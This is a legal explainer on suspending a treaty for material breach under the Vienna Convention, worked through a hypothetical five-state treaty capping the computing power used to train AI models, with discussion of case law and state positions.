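# Suspending a treaty for suspected material breach: Vienna Convention Articles 60 and 65, withdrawal clauses, and how fast a party could leave an AI agreement

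## What it means to suspend a treaty, and which rules apply

The law of treaties is the international law on how states make, apply and end their written agreements. Its central text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a UN conference adopted on 22 May 1969 and which has been in force since 27 January 1980. Under Article 60, a party may stop performing a treaty after another party has committed a material breach, which means roughly an unjustified rejection of the treaty or a violation of something essential to it. This right has conditions, and a party that gets the facts or the procedure wrong may itself be in breach.

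If one party to an agreement to limit AI development secretly ignores the limit, a party that keeps to it may fall behind and be unable to catch up. The complying party will therefore want to know how soon it may lawfully stop complying.

Suppose five states, A to E, conclude a treaty with a compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model. Each state declares how many advanced AI chips it holds and where they are, and admits inspectors to the declared sites. The treaty is in force for all five and has no clause on breach, suspension or withdrawal. Months later, A's intelligence service detects a large, steady power draw at a site B has never declared, and learns of a chip shipment missing from B's declarations. A suspects a secret training run above the cap. B denies it, and no inspector has been inside the building.

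### Treaties, parties and good faith

Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is an agreement between states, in writing, that international law governs. The title on the document does not matter. The International Law Commission, in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), pointed out that an exchange of notes, an "agreed minute" or a "memorandum of understanding" can fall under the law of treaties just as a formal convention does. (The Commission is the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, and its commentary is still a good guide to what the drafters had in mind.)

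A state is a party once it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Signature alone is often not enough, because many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act by which the state confirms its consent to the other states. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed such a treaty has only a narrow duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join.

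Parties owe much more, because under Article 26 every treaty in force binds them and they must perform it in good faith. The International Law Commission called this rule, known as *pacta sunt servanda*, the fundamental principle of the law of treaties. Good faith requires more than following a treaty's wording. The Commission cited advisory opinions of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, on treaty clauses that forbade discrimination against minorities. In the Court's view, a state could not escape such a clause by applying it to the letter while discriminating in fact. Some members of the Commission also wanted an express ban on acts calculated to frustrate a treaty's purpose, but the Commission left it out because it thought the duty of good faith already covered such acts.

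This matters for a compute cap, because a party could easily follow its wording while evading its purpose. If B split one large training run into pieces that each stayed below the limit, it would struggle to defend this as good-faith performance, even if the treaty did not mention splitting. B also could not cite its own secrecy laws to turn inspectors away, since Article 27 bars a party from using domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

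Article 26 also binds A, though, and suspicion alone does not change A's legal obligations. Until A has a lawful basis for stopping, it must stay within the cap, keep declaring its chips and let the inspectors in.

### Suspension, termination and withdrawal

Termination ends a treaty permanently, while withdrawal removes one party and leaves the treaty in force among the others. Under Article 55, a treaty does not lapse merely because departures leave fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. In both cases, Article 70 frees the departing or former parties from further performance but preserves the rights and obligations that earlier performance created. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, as with the invented treaty, Article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the departing state must give at least twelve months'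 notice.

Under Article 72, suspending a treaty temporarily releases the states concerned from performing it towards one another but does not otherwise change their legal relations under it. The International Law Commission described the legal tie as remaining intact while only the operation of the provisions stops. A state that has suspended a treaty is therefore still a party to it. When the suspension ends, its duties resume, and it does not have to sign or ratify the treaty again.

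Suspension also imposes a duty that people easily overlook. While it lasts, the parties must "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty". The Commission regarded this duty as part of the concept of suspension and derived it from good faith. Its 1966 draft covered only acts tending to make resumption *impossible*. The final text uses "obstruct", which on an ordinary reading covers a good deal more.

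If A has lawfully suspended the whole treaty in relation to every other party, it may train a model above the compute cap, because Article 72 releases it from that obligation. It would have a weaker case for destroying its chip records or removing monitoring equipment, since inspectors might then be unable to establish a reliable count later. Publishing the new model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware could then run) is a harder case. Nobody could recall them, and a cap might make little sense afterwards, but A could answer that the treaty limits only training. Article 72 does not settle the matter, so negotiators who care about it would do better to write down what a suspending party must preserve.

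### The limited list of grounds

A state cannot suspend a treaty merely because it has come to distrust its partners. Article 42(2) allows suspension, termination and withdrawal only under the terms of the treaty itself or the Convention. The International Law Commission described a treaty's continuance in force as the normal state of things, and it meant the Convention's list of grounds to be exhaustive, apart from any that the parties write into their own treaty. It considered making long disuse a separate ground but decided against it, because when a treaty lapses through disuse, the legal basis is that all the parties have tacitly agreed to end it.

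The Commission also took the same words to mean that a state must "apply" all of the Convention, including the procedure in what is now Article 65. In most cases, that procedure requires written notice and a wait of at least three months. On that reading, a state that skips the procedure has not suspended the treaty as the Convention requires, even if it has an excellent ground for suspension.

For the invented treaty the grounds come down to a short list. A treaty clause may permit suspension, though this treaty has none. All the parties may consent to it, after consulting any state that has accepted the treaty but for which it is not yet in force. A party may invoke a material breach by another. It may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent,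 and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. (The Convention has a few further grounds for special situations, such as temporary impossibility of performance or a later treaty on the same subject.)

Material breach is the ground left to A. B is unlikely to consent to a suspension aimed at itself, and fundamental change of circumstances does not look promising. States that cap computing power presumably do so because they expect AI to advance quickly, so they could not easily claim later that they had not foreseen the advance.

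Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop a wrong. They fall under the law of state responsibility, a separate body of law that Article 73 of the Convention leaves untouched. A countermeasure may excuse the state's failure to perform a particular obligation, but it does not suspend the treaty.

### Which states the Convention binds

More than half of the world's states are parties to the Convention, according to the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), but that figure doesn't show whether the likely parties to a serious AI agreement are among them. The Dutch government's treaty database lists every signature, ratification and reservation under *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, with the latest entry dated 9 June 2026. A reservation is a statement by a state that excludes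 or modifies part of a treaty for itself. The reservations that matter here concern Article 66, which allows either side of an unresolved dispute about suspension to start conciliation without the other's agreement.

| State | Status | Position on Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Party since 1997 | Reservation |
| Russia | Party since 1986 (as the Soviet Union) | Reservation: every party to the dispute must consent |
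| United Kingdom | Ratified in 1971; in force since 1980 | Accepts it, and objects to states that do not |
| United States | Signed in 1970, never ratified | Not a party |
| France | Neither signed nor joined | Not a party |
| India | Neither signed nor joined | Not a party |

So three of the six are parties. But the Convention's rules on suspension apply even less widely than this suggests, because on 5 June 1987 the United Kingdom objected to the Soviet Union's reservation rejecting compulsory dispute settlement. Those rules are all in Part V of the Convention (Articles 42 to 72). The British government argued that compulsory dispute settlement was inseparable from the rest of Part V, and that a state that rejected it could not have the benefit of the rest. It therefore did not regard Part V as in force between itself and the Soviet Union, and said it would treat any later reservation of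 the kind the same way. The Dutch government's treaty database shows no separate British objection to China's 1997 reservation, but the 1987 statement seems broad enough to cover it.

An objection may not go that far. Under Article 21(3), an objection that leaves a treaty in force between two states removes only the provisions to which the reservation relates, and only to the extent of the reservation, which here might mean Article 66 alone. But if the British position is taken as it stands, the Convention's rules on suspension apply as treaty law between only one of the fifteen pairs among the six states, China and Russia.

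Between the other pairs, the rules have to come from customary international law, which binds states because states in general follow it and accept it as law. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can bind outsiders in this way. France and the United States have both accepted that much of the Convention is customary law. In an answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said it did not intend to join, mainly because it found the Convention's treatment of *jus cogens* (fundamental norms that override any conflicting treaty) too imprecise and open to abuse. It added that the Convention codifies custom on very many points.

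The American position is similar. President Nixon asked the Senate for its consent in the message printed as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has never given it. Still, legal guidance from NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, states that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom, citing the Secretary of State's report of 1971 and a federal appeals court ruling of 2000. Ratification might not change much between the United States and its main rivals. In 1971 the United States announced that, if it ever joined, it would refuse relations with Syria under the provisions of Part V affected by Syria's rejection of compulsory conciliation. If it did the same with China and Russia, custom would still govern between them.

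India has made no commitment under the Convention. But customary international law does not depend on a state's signature, so any part of the Convention that counts as custom also applies to India.

The phrase "whatever part" matters because some of Part V may not be custom. The British objection of 1987 rests on the view that some of its rules were progressive development, meaning new law made by the Vienna conference rather than a record of what states already did. Such rules need separate proof that states have since accepted them as custom. If A and B were the United States and China, A's lawyers would have to check whether each rule binds independently of the Convention. In the same statement, Britain also maintained that customary law allows a state to go beyond Article 60 in answering certain breaches, provided that its measures are reasonable and proportionate, a view that might help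 A.

The Convention also applies only to agreements between states. If an international organisation joined an AI treaty, the Convention would still apply, under Article 3, among the treaty's member states that are parties to the Convention, but the organisation's own rights and duties would need another legal basis.

### Commitments that are not treaties

None of this applies to a political commitment, which is a promise that governments make without meaning to create legal obligations. Article 2's definition of a treaty has no explicit test of intention. The International Law Commission debated adding one and concluded that, so far as intention was relevant, the words "governed by international law" already covered it. A government can drop a political commitment the same day, without grounds or notice, and not break the law of treaties, though other governments may trust it less afterward.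 If A to E had adopted their compute cap as a political commitment, B's secret training run would not have breached a treaty.

Most of the AI arrangements of September 2026 are of this lighter kind. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It could not be a treaty as the Convention defines one, because companies are not states.

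The dialogue between the United States and China comes closer to being a treaty, since both sides are states. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 25 September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and Beijing's statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, 2026). As the press has described it, the arrangement is to talk, with no limit on AI development that either side could suspend. Calling it a dialogue would not prevent a later document from being a treaty if the two governments put obligations in writing and meant international law to govern them. As of 7 October 2026, they do not appear to have published such a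 text.

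## What counts as a material breach

Article 60(3) of the Vienna Convention defines two kinds of material breach. Paragraph (a) covers repudiation, meaning that a party rejects the treaty as no longer binding without a ground that the Convention accepts. Paragraph (b) covers violating a provision that is "essential" to achieving the treaty's object or purpose. If B's conduct fits neither, A cannot suspend the compute-cap treaty under Article 60, but it may still demand that B stop and repair the damage, and it may have a case for countermeasures.

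### A breach does not end a treaty by itself

Even a very serious breach leaves the treaty in force, as the International Law Commission agreed in 1966. The Commission added that a state may not simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. The injured state only gains a right to "invoke" the breach "as a ground" for suspension or termination, a phrase the Commission chose to rule out arbitrary declarations. If the accused state denies the breach, or admits it but denies that it was material, the two states have a legal dispute and must try to settle it peacefully.

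The Commission was cautious partly because it found that many governments had cited a violation as a pretext for leaving a treaty they wanted to leave for other reasons, and had been unwilling to discuss the law seriously. Some legal writers wanted a broad right to abandon a broken treaty, because no international machinery could force a violator to comply. Others worried that states would use trivial or invented breaches to escape treaties they had come to find embarrassing. A few members of the Commission thought the right too dangerous to recognise unless its use was subject to compulsory review by the International Court of Justice. The Commission recognised it anyway, and dealt with the procedural safeguards in a separate article.

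### Repudiation

Repudiation is usually the easier form of material breach to prove, because a state that repudiates a treaty normally announces it. In a border dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, an ad hoc tribunal with administrative support from the Permanent Court of Arbitration held in its *Partial Award* (2016) that repudiation involves rejecting the treaty as a whole. It reasoned that a party should not have to keep performing a treaty that the other side has clearly and definitively rejected. Croatia had accused Slovenia of repudiating their arbitration agreement, but the accusation failed because Slovenia had insisted throughout that the agreement was still in force.

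B is in much the same position as Slovenia. It denies the secret training run and still accepts the treaty. Even if B admitted the run and argued that the cap didn't cover it, it would be disputing what the treaty means, which is not a rejection of the treaty. An interpretation could perhaps be so implausible that it amounted to a rejection, but A would find that hard to show.

Repudiation does not release anyone automatically either. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts in the 1960s, pointed out in his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963) that a state could otherwise escape its engagements just by renouncing them. If A declares that the cap no longer binds it, and turns out to have been wrong about B, that declaration could itself be a repudiation under limb (a).

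### Essential provisions, including ancillary ones

Most disputes will be about limb (b), and so about which provisions are "essential". Waldock's predecessor, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, had proposed a demanding test that required a "fundamental" breach, one that went to the root of the treaty relationship. The breach would have had to destroy the treaty's value for the other party, defeat the treaty's purposes, or justify concluding that the violator could not be trusted to perform in future.

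Waldock thought the word "fundamental" set the standard rather high, and he preferred "material". He worried that "fundamental" might suggest that only a treaty's central provisions counted. A clause requiring arbitration of disputes, for example, is ancillary to the main purpose of almost any treaty that contains one. But a state may have agreed to the treaty only because of that clause, and if the other party then refuses to arbitrate, the first state loses something its consent depended on.

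The International Law Commission adopted this reasoning in 1966. It considered that an ancillary provision may still be essential to the effective execution of the treaty. It also explained that limb (b) protects *any* object or purpose, so a state need not show that the breach concerned the most important one.

On this approach, all the main duties in the invented treaty are probably essential. The chip declarations and inspections are ancillary to the cap, but A would have had little reason to accept a cap on its own training runs if it could not check anyone else's. It is harder to say what follows when B violates an essential provision only slightly.

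### Does the violation itself have to be serious?

Limb (b) requires the violated provision to be essential but doesn't require the violation to be serious. Read literally, it oddly treats even a tiny violation of an essential provision as a material breach, but not a flagrant violation of an inessential one.

The drafting history can support either side. In Waldock's 1963 draft, the main form of material breach was one "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" certain important provisions. Neither the 1966 draft nor the Convention includes those words, which suggests that the drafters dropped the requirement. But in its commentary on the 1966 draft, the International Law Commission reported that its members unanimously agreed that only a breach "of a serious character" should allow suspension or termination. They may have thought that limiting the rule to essential provisions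 was enough to guarantee seriousness, but if so, they overlooked small violations of those provisions.

In comments from 1967 collected by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) warned that it would often be hard to determine whether a breach was "material". Japan expected disputes over the phrase "object and purpose" and wanted a standing body competent to decide them.

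Scholars disagree about whether a trivial breach of an essential provision is material. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of US foreign relations law (1987), an influential private summary of the law, requires a "significant" violation of such a provision. Frederic Kirgis's 1989 article appears to lean the same way, while Mohammed Gomaa's 1996 book is usually read as rejecting that threshold. Lawyers cite Bruno Simma and Christian Tams's commentary on Article 60 for both views. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) cites it to support the view that a trivial breach may not be material, but others group Simma and Tams with Gomaa.

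The literal reading has the advantage of being simple, and under it a violator could not excuse repeated small breaches of a limit by arguing that each is too minor to matter. But it would also let a party suspend an entire treaty because a report arrived a day late, which is the kind of pretext the Commission was worried about.

The Convention's rules of interpretation probably exclude trivial violations. Under Article 31, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of its object and purpose. Article 32 allows an interpreter to turn to the drafting records if that meaning leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Suspending a treaty over a day's delay seems unreasonable enough to qualify, and the records then indicate that a breach must be serious. Neither the text nor the commentary provides a measure for the wide range of violations between the trivial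 and the grave.

Another way to deal with small violations would be to call them material but limit the response. Article 60 allows suspension of a treaty "in whole or in part", and Simma and Tams argue that the response should be proportionate to the breach. Gomaa disagrees and would not require any proportionality beyond what Article 60 already contains. If Simma and Tams are right, a minor violation of the cap might let A suspend a minor duty of its own without freeing it from the cap altogether.

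### Namibia and Nicaragua

International courts have rarely had to apply limb (b). The best-known instance is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and the Security Council asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

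The Court used the Convention's definition of material breach even though the Convention was not yet in force. Chatinakrob notes that the Court considered the Convention's rules on the subject to have in many respects codified existing custom. This matters for states that are not parties to the Convention, because only the customary rules bind them. The Court treated the General Assembly's resolution as exercising a right to end a relationship after a "deliberate and persistent" violation that destroys what the relationship was for.

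This sentence is weaker support for a high threshold than it looks, though lawyers who favour one often quote it. The Court was describing South Africa's conduct, which would have met almost any test, so it did not need to decide how much less would have been enough. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge on the Court, dissented. According to Chatinakrob, he argued that opposing the existence of an obligation is different from repudiating it. B could use that argument if it claimed that the cap did not apply to its training run.

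In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court distinguished between acts of different gravity under a 1956 treaty of friendship. It found that the United States had undermined the whole spirit of the treaty by mining Nicaragua's ports and attacking them directly. Certain acts of economic pressure contradicted the treaty's purpose less flagrantly, and the Court did not think they were calculated to defeat that purpose. The comparison with Article 60 is imperfect because Nicaragua was complaining about acts that deprived the treaty of its purpose and was not trying to leave it. The Croatia/Slovenia tribunal still relied on the judgment as one of its two precedents.

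### Croatia and Slovenia: a blatant breach that was not enough

Croatia and Slovenia had disputed their land and sea border since becoming independent from Yugoslavia. Slovenia joined the European Union first, and in 2008 it raised reservations that held up parts of Croatia's accession talks. Under an agreement of 4 November 2009, the two governments sent the border dispute to five arbitrators and Slovenia lifted its reservations. Croatia joined the EU in July 2013. The arbitrators held their hearing in June 2014 and began to deliberate in private.

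On 22 July 2015, Croatian and Serbian newspapers published recordings of two phone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed, and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's agents in the case. Sekolec told Drenik how the tribunal seemed to be leaning on particular issues, and they discussed how he might influence another arbitrator at a private dinner. Drenik also suggested copying documents onto his computer so that the files would show him as their author. Both resigned within days. Nobody has explained in the proceedings who recorded the calls.

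Croatia first asked the tribunal to suspend its work and consider the damage. On 30 July, eight days after the story broke, it sent Slovenia a diplomatic note. Croatia claimed one or more material breaches, cited Article 60(1), and gave notice under Article 65 that it proposed to terminate the agreement "forthwith". It also announced that it would stop applying the agreement that day. It argued that the secret contacts had damaged the record beyond repair, because nobody could separate proper evidence from what Drenik had secretly added.

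Croatia took no further part, but the tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration carried on with two replacement arbitrators and heard Slovenia in March 2016. Slovenia conceded that the contacts had violated the agreed procedures but argued that Drenik had exceeded her authority. The tribunal rejected that defence because she had been acting as Slovenia's agent at the time. It called both people's conduct a "blatant violation" of the rules.

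Slovenia also argued that only "a gross infringement of an essential provision" could count as a material breach, citing a 1970 article by Bruno Simma, one of the five arbitrators. The tribunal did not adopt the phrase and observed that limb (b) does not refer to the intensity or gravity of a breach. But it concluded from the text and from the Namibia and Nicaragua cases that a party may terminate a treaty for such a breach only if the breach defeats the treaty's object and purpose.

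To apply that condition, the tribunal first identified the agreement's purposes. One was to clear the way for Croatia to join the EU, which had already happened. The other was to settle the border under the agreed rules, so the outcome depended on whether Slovenia's breaches had made a proper settlement impossible.

The arbitrators found nothing in the two documents Sekolec had submitted that the parties had not already put forward openly. The tribunal had new members whose independence nobody had questioned, and it was ready to consider another round of oral argument. It believed this restored the balance between the parties. According to GPIL's *Arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia*, the tribunal therefore decided unanimously that Croatia had not been entitled to terminate the agreement, which remained in force.

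Croatia never accepted this. In its *Press release on the Arbitral Tribunal’s decision concerning legal implications*, the Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs maintained that Slovenia's breach had been material and that the agreement could no longer achieve its purpose. It called the award a missed opportunity to restore confidence in the tribunal. Some legal scholars have agreed that the breach was material.

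The tribunal's reasoning is flawed because it required the *breach* to defeat the treaty's purpose. Limb (b) requires only that the *provision* breached be essential to achieving that purpose, which is much easier to show. *Material breach of a treaty* (Xiouri, 2019) argues that the tribunal read the definition strictly, arguably to protect treaty stability, and departed somewhat from its wording. The tribunal's test looks rather like part of Fitzmaurice's old test of "fundamental" breach, which the Commission had abandoned as too narrow. But Fitzmaurice would also have accepted a breach that destroyed all confidence in the other side's future performance, and Croatia might have had a better case on that ground.

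The tribunal's approach also creates a problem for a state that has to decide quickly, because the violator may be able to cure a breach after the injured state has reacted. The tribunal judged the breach after almost a year of repairs, and it acknowledged that Croatia could not have known in July 2015 whether the purpose was still achievable. It considered Croatia's first step, asking the tribunal to examine the damage, appropriate.

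A could distinguish the case on the ground that Croatia wanted to terminate the agreement and the tribunal framed its condition in terms of termination. A only wants a temporary suspension, so it could argue that a lesser breach should be enough. B would reply that Article 60(3) uses one definition of material breach for both termination and suspension. That seems correct on the text, although a tribunal might still hesitate to require the same degree of damage for a temporary measure.

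### Four breaches of the compute cap

The invented treaty has a fairly clear purpose: to keep every party's training runs below the cap and let the parties see that the others are complying. Whether a given breach is material depends heavily on which reading of limb (b) a tribunal adopts.

| What B has done | Literal reading | Violation must be significant | Breach must defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
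| Trained a model at ten times the cap | Material | Material | Probably material |
| Exceeded the cap once, by 2% | Material | Probably not | No |
| Filed a complete chip declaration a week late | Material if declarations are essential | No | No |
| Kept inspectors out of a declared site | Material if inspections are essential | Material if the refusal lasts | Depends on whether a later visit could still establish the facts |

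A training run at ten times the cap is the clearest case. A would have a strong argument that B could not restore the earlier position, even if B tried to follow Slovenia's example by apologising, deleting the model and inviting inspectors to watch. The parties would struggle to confirm that B had kept no copy, and B's engineers would still know what they had learned from training the model. The border case was easier to repair because the arbitrators had a complete record of the pleadings and could start again with new members.

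An overshoot of 2% is a violation, and the cap is as essential as any provision in the treaty, so on the literal reading A could suspend. In practice, B would first dispute the measurement. If the parties can estimate a run's computing power only to within 5%, an overshoot of 2% may be impossible to establish. Even if A established it, a single run slightly above the limit would leave the cap working much as before.

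Ten such runs in a row, however, each 2% over, would be hard to explain as accidents and would come closer to the "deliberate and persistent" violation in the Namibia opinion. For isolated cases, A might do better with a limited response outside Article 60. Fitzmaurice recognised that one party's breach may sometimes justify exactly corresponding non-observance by the other while the treaty continues. Today a lawyer would probably analyse that as a countermeasure.

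The late declaration is the best argument against the literal reading. It is hard to believe that the drafters wanted A to be able to abandon the cap because B filed its declaration a week late. The nineteenth-century jurist W. E. Hall, whom Waldock quoted at length, observed that a party may commit slight infractions of a treaty without affecting any essential part. Hall thought that letting others repudiate the whole treaty over such infractions would reward states inclined to "play fast and loose" with their obligations.

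An incomplete declaration may be far more serious than a late one. A has learned of a chip shipment that does not appear in B's declarations. Under the invented treaty, inspectors may visit only declared sites, so if B omits the chips and their location, inspectors will never see them. If the shipment was large enough for a run above the cap, A could plausibly argue that the omission was a material breach even before anyone knew what B had done with the chips.

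### Why a refused inspection may be the stronger claim

Suppose B turns inspectors away from a site it has declared. A no longer has to show that B trained anything there. The duty to admit inspectors is a separate obligation, and it is essential in the Commission's sense if the parties would not have accepted the cap without it.

Waldock's 1963 draft supports this by analogy. It listed refusal to carry out a binding arbitration clause as a material breach in itself, alongside repudiation and substantial violations of important provisions. The final text has no such list, so the draft isn't conclusive. But his argument about arbitration applies at least as well to inspections, because they give the parties a reason to rely on the treaty every day, not just a way to get help if a dispute arises.

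In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council similarly decided that Iraq was in material breach of its disarmament obligations, in particular through its failure to cooperate with UN inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is only an analogy, because the Council was enforcing its own resolutions, not applying Article 60. But it shows that governments were willing to call a failure to cooperate a material breach, regardless of what the inspectors might have found.

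In practice, A would find a refused inspection easier to prove than a secret training run. It would need only the inspectors' account of who stopped them, when and where. Proving the training run would mean connecting a power draw and a missing shipment to a particular use of particular chips, and A might have to reveal how its intelligence service obtained the information. B would probably excuse a refused inspection rather than deny it, citing a fire in the building, for example, or a defect in the inspectors' paperwork.

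Some excuses would be valid, and a delay of a few hours would face the same objection as a late declaration. B could also argue, following the Croatia/Slovenia award, that it cured the breach by letting the inspectors in a month later. The strength of that argument should depend on what the inspectors can still find out. If the chips have stayed under seal and the usage logs are intact, a late inspection may still serve its purpose. If B has had a month to move the hardware and wipe the logs, it no longer can, and A would have a respectable case even under the tribunal's strict test.

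In the running example, however, B has never declared the building that worries A, and the treaty requires B to admit inspectors only to declared sites. B can therefore refuse to open the building without violating the inspection clause. A would instead have to show that B was keeping chips there and should have declared them, which brings back much of the difficulty of proof.

The negotiators could have avoided this by including challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site that another has not declared, as in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could also have listed the violations they regarded as material, with a margin of error for the cap and a maximum delay for inspections, since Article 60(4) preserves any treaty provision on the consequences of a breach. The provision would have to address those consequences specifically. Slovenia argued that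 its agreement with Croatia did so by giving the arbitrators power to settle disputes. The tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration disagreed, because a clause on who decides a dispute does not determine what a party may do when the other breaks the treaty.

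## Which parties may suspend, and towards whom

Even if B has committed a material breach, A may not be free to respond alone. Article 60 has one rule for treaties with two parties and three for treaties with more. All four allow suspension in whole or in part, but they differ on who may act and which relationships the suspension may cover.

| Rule | Who may act | Measure | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|---|
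| Article 60(1), two-party treaty | The other party | Suspension or termination | The defaulting state |
| Article 60(2)(a) | All the other parties, unanimously | Suspension or termination | The defaulting state alone, or every party |
| Article 60(2)(b) | A specially affected party, alone | Suspension | The defaulting state alone |
| Article 60(2)(c) | Any party except the defaulting state, alone, if one breach radically changes every party's position | Suspension | Every other party |

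### Treaties with two parties

If A and B were the only parties, A could invoke the breach as a ground for suspending or terminating the treaty, because a state need not keep performing for a partner that does not perform. Belgium relied on this principle before the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1937, claiming that it could stop observing one provision of an 1863 treaty on the waters of the Meuse because the Netherlands had broken that provision. The Court found no Dutch violation and so never ruled on the argument. But Judge Anzilotti, in a dissent that the International Law Commission quoted, called the principle "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it must apply between states.

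If a treaty has more than two parties, a state acting alone can suspend it but not terminate it. The Commission reasoned that the other parties' interests also count, and that suspension normally gives the injured state enough protection.

### All the other parties together

A, C, D and E may suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement. They can do so for all five states, or only between themselves and B, which leaves the compute cap in force among the four of them. If E is B's ally, it can block either option by refusing to agree.

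Waldock saw a plausible case for letting a two-thirds majority expel a violator. He decided against it because his 1963 draft let any party end its own treaty relations with the violator, which seemed to make expulsion unnecessary. The Convention then reduced that individual right to suspension without adding a majority vote, so a single government can now block a violator's expulsion.

A and C could not get around E by making a separate deal. Article 58 lets some of the parties agree to suspend a treaty temporarily between themselves, but only if this leaves the other parties' rights and duties unaffected and is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An agreement between A and C to ignore the cap would meet neither condition, because D and E accepted limits in return for limits on A and C.

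The rule is less clear if E helped B carry out the secret training run. Article 60(2) refers to a breach by "one of the parties" and does not specify whether a second violator has a vote. The sensible reading is that E would also be a defaulting state and could not veto the response to B's breach, because otherwise any two violators could block action against each other.

Suspending the treaty towards B would release B as well as the four states that want it to comply. While the suspension lasted, those states would have no legal claim to B's compliance with the cap, though they could still hold B responsible for what it had already done.

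### A specially affected party

Article 60(2)(b) works well when a treaty is a set of two-way relationships. Suppose five states, A to E, promise not to detain one another's merchant ships, and B seizes several of A's. A is specially affected because the breach harms it in particular. A may therefore suspend the promise towards B but must still keep it towards C, D and E.

Some members of the International Law Commission doubted whether a state should be able to suspend even this much of a "law-making" treaty, one that sets general standards of conduct. But the Commission thought it unfair to let a violator enforce a treaty against the state it had injured, and it made no exception for such treaties.

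A might qualify as specially affected if it is B's closest competitor in AI, although B would answer that a secret training run threatens all four other parties equally. Even if A won that argument, it would gain little. It could withhold its chip declarations from B and, if the parties send their own nationals as inspectors, turn away B's. But it could not exceed the cap towards B alone, because any training run above the cap would also break A's promise to C, D and E.

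### The rule for disarmament treaties

The International Law Commission wrote Article 60(2)(c) for treaties in which one party's breach tends to undermine the whole arrangement, and paragraph 8 of its commentary gives disarmament treaties as the example. A party to such a treaty cannot stop performing towards the violator without also violating its duties to everyone else. But if it keeps performing, it may be unable to protect itself while the violator arms. The Commission therefore concluded that any party must be able to suspend the treaty in its relations with all the others, without first obtaining their agreement.

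The idea goes back to Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor. In Waldock's summary, Fitzmaurice classified multilateral treaties by the kind of obligation they contain. Some obligations are reciprocal, like the promise about merchant ships, and an injured party may withhold them from the violator. Others are interdependent, meaning each party's performance depends on equal or corresponding performance by all the rest. If one party broke such an obligation, the others could stop performing it altogether. Fitzmaurice put law-making treaties, among others, in a separate category of "self-existent" obligations, which a state must perform whatever the others do.

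Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959) also listed continued performance by the other parties as a condition that international law implies in every treaty. He distinguished non-performance on such grounds from termination because the treaty generally survives and performance is expected to resume once the cause of the non-performance has gone.

Waldock doubted that these categories were decisive under existing law, and he did not base his 1963 draft on them. He noted that even a law-making treaty creates a contractual tie between any two of its parties. In his view, forbidding an innocent party to break that tie would almost amount to protecting the violator. If a breach also frustrated the treaty's object and purpose between the parties not involved in it, any of them could withdraw. He meant this for extreme cases, in which a default by a key state, or by several states,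 went far to undermine the whole treaty.

After governments commented on special types of treaty, the Commission replaced this exit with the rule in paragraph (c). Waldock's version let the innocent party withdraw, but paragraph (c) only lets it suspend. The rule also brings back Fitzmaurice's interdependent obligations in different words. It applies only if the treaty is "of such a character" that a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position with respect to further performance.

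### Does this breach have to change everything?

Read literally, that condition describes the treaty, not the particular breach. A would have to show that a compute cap is the kind of treaty in which one party's breach changes the position of all the others. If it is, any material breach would be enough, including a small one if small breaches can be material.

But the International Law Commission explained the rule with cases in which a breach does radically change every party's position, which suggests that the actual breach must do so. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility use nearly the same words about injured states and apply them to the breach itself. This seems the better reading of Article 60 too. The rule lets A suspend its duties to three innocent states because A would otherwise face a serious threat, and a training run 2% over the cap hardly creates one.

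At the Vienna conference in 1968, Venezuela proposed a lower threshold, under which a breach would only have to change the parties' position "substantially". The conference's main working committee rejected the proposal by 51 votes to 3, with 38 abstentions (United Nations, 1971). The vote is weak evidence about the threshold because the same amendment would also have dropped the requirement of unanimity in paragraph (a), and delegates may have been voting against that change.

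A training run at ten times the cap should satisfy either reading if the treaty limits a technology that gives its owner a large military or economic advantage. B might object that "every party" includes E, which has no AI industry and could not train a model near the cap. A could reply that E also gave up an option, and did so because the others had accepted the same limit. E's inability to use that option should not matter much, since many parties to disarmament treaties could never have built the weapons concerned.

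### From "suspend" to "invoke"

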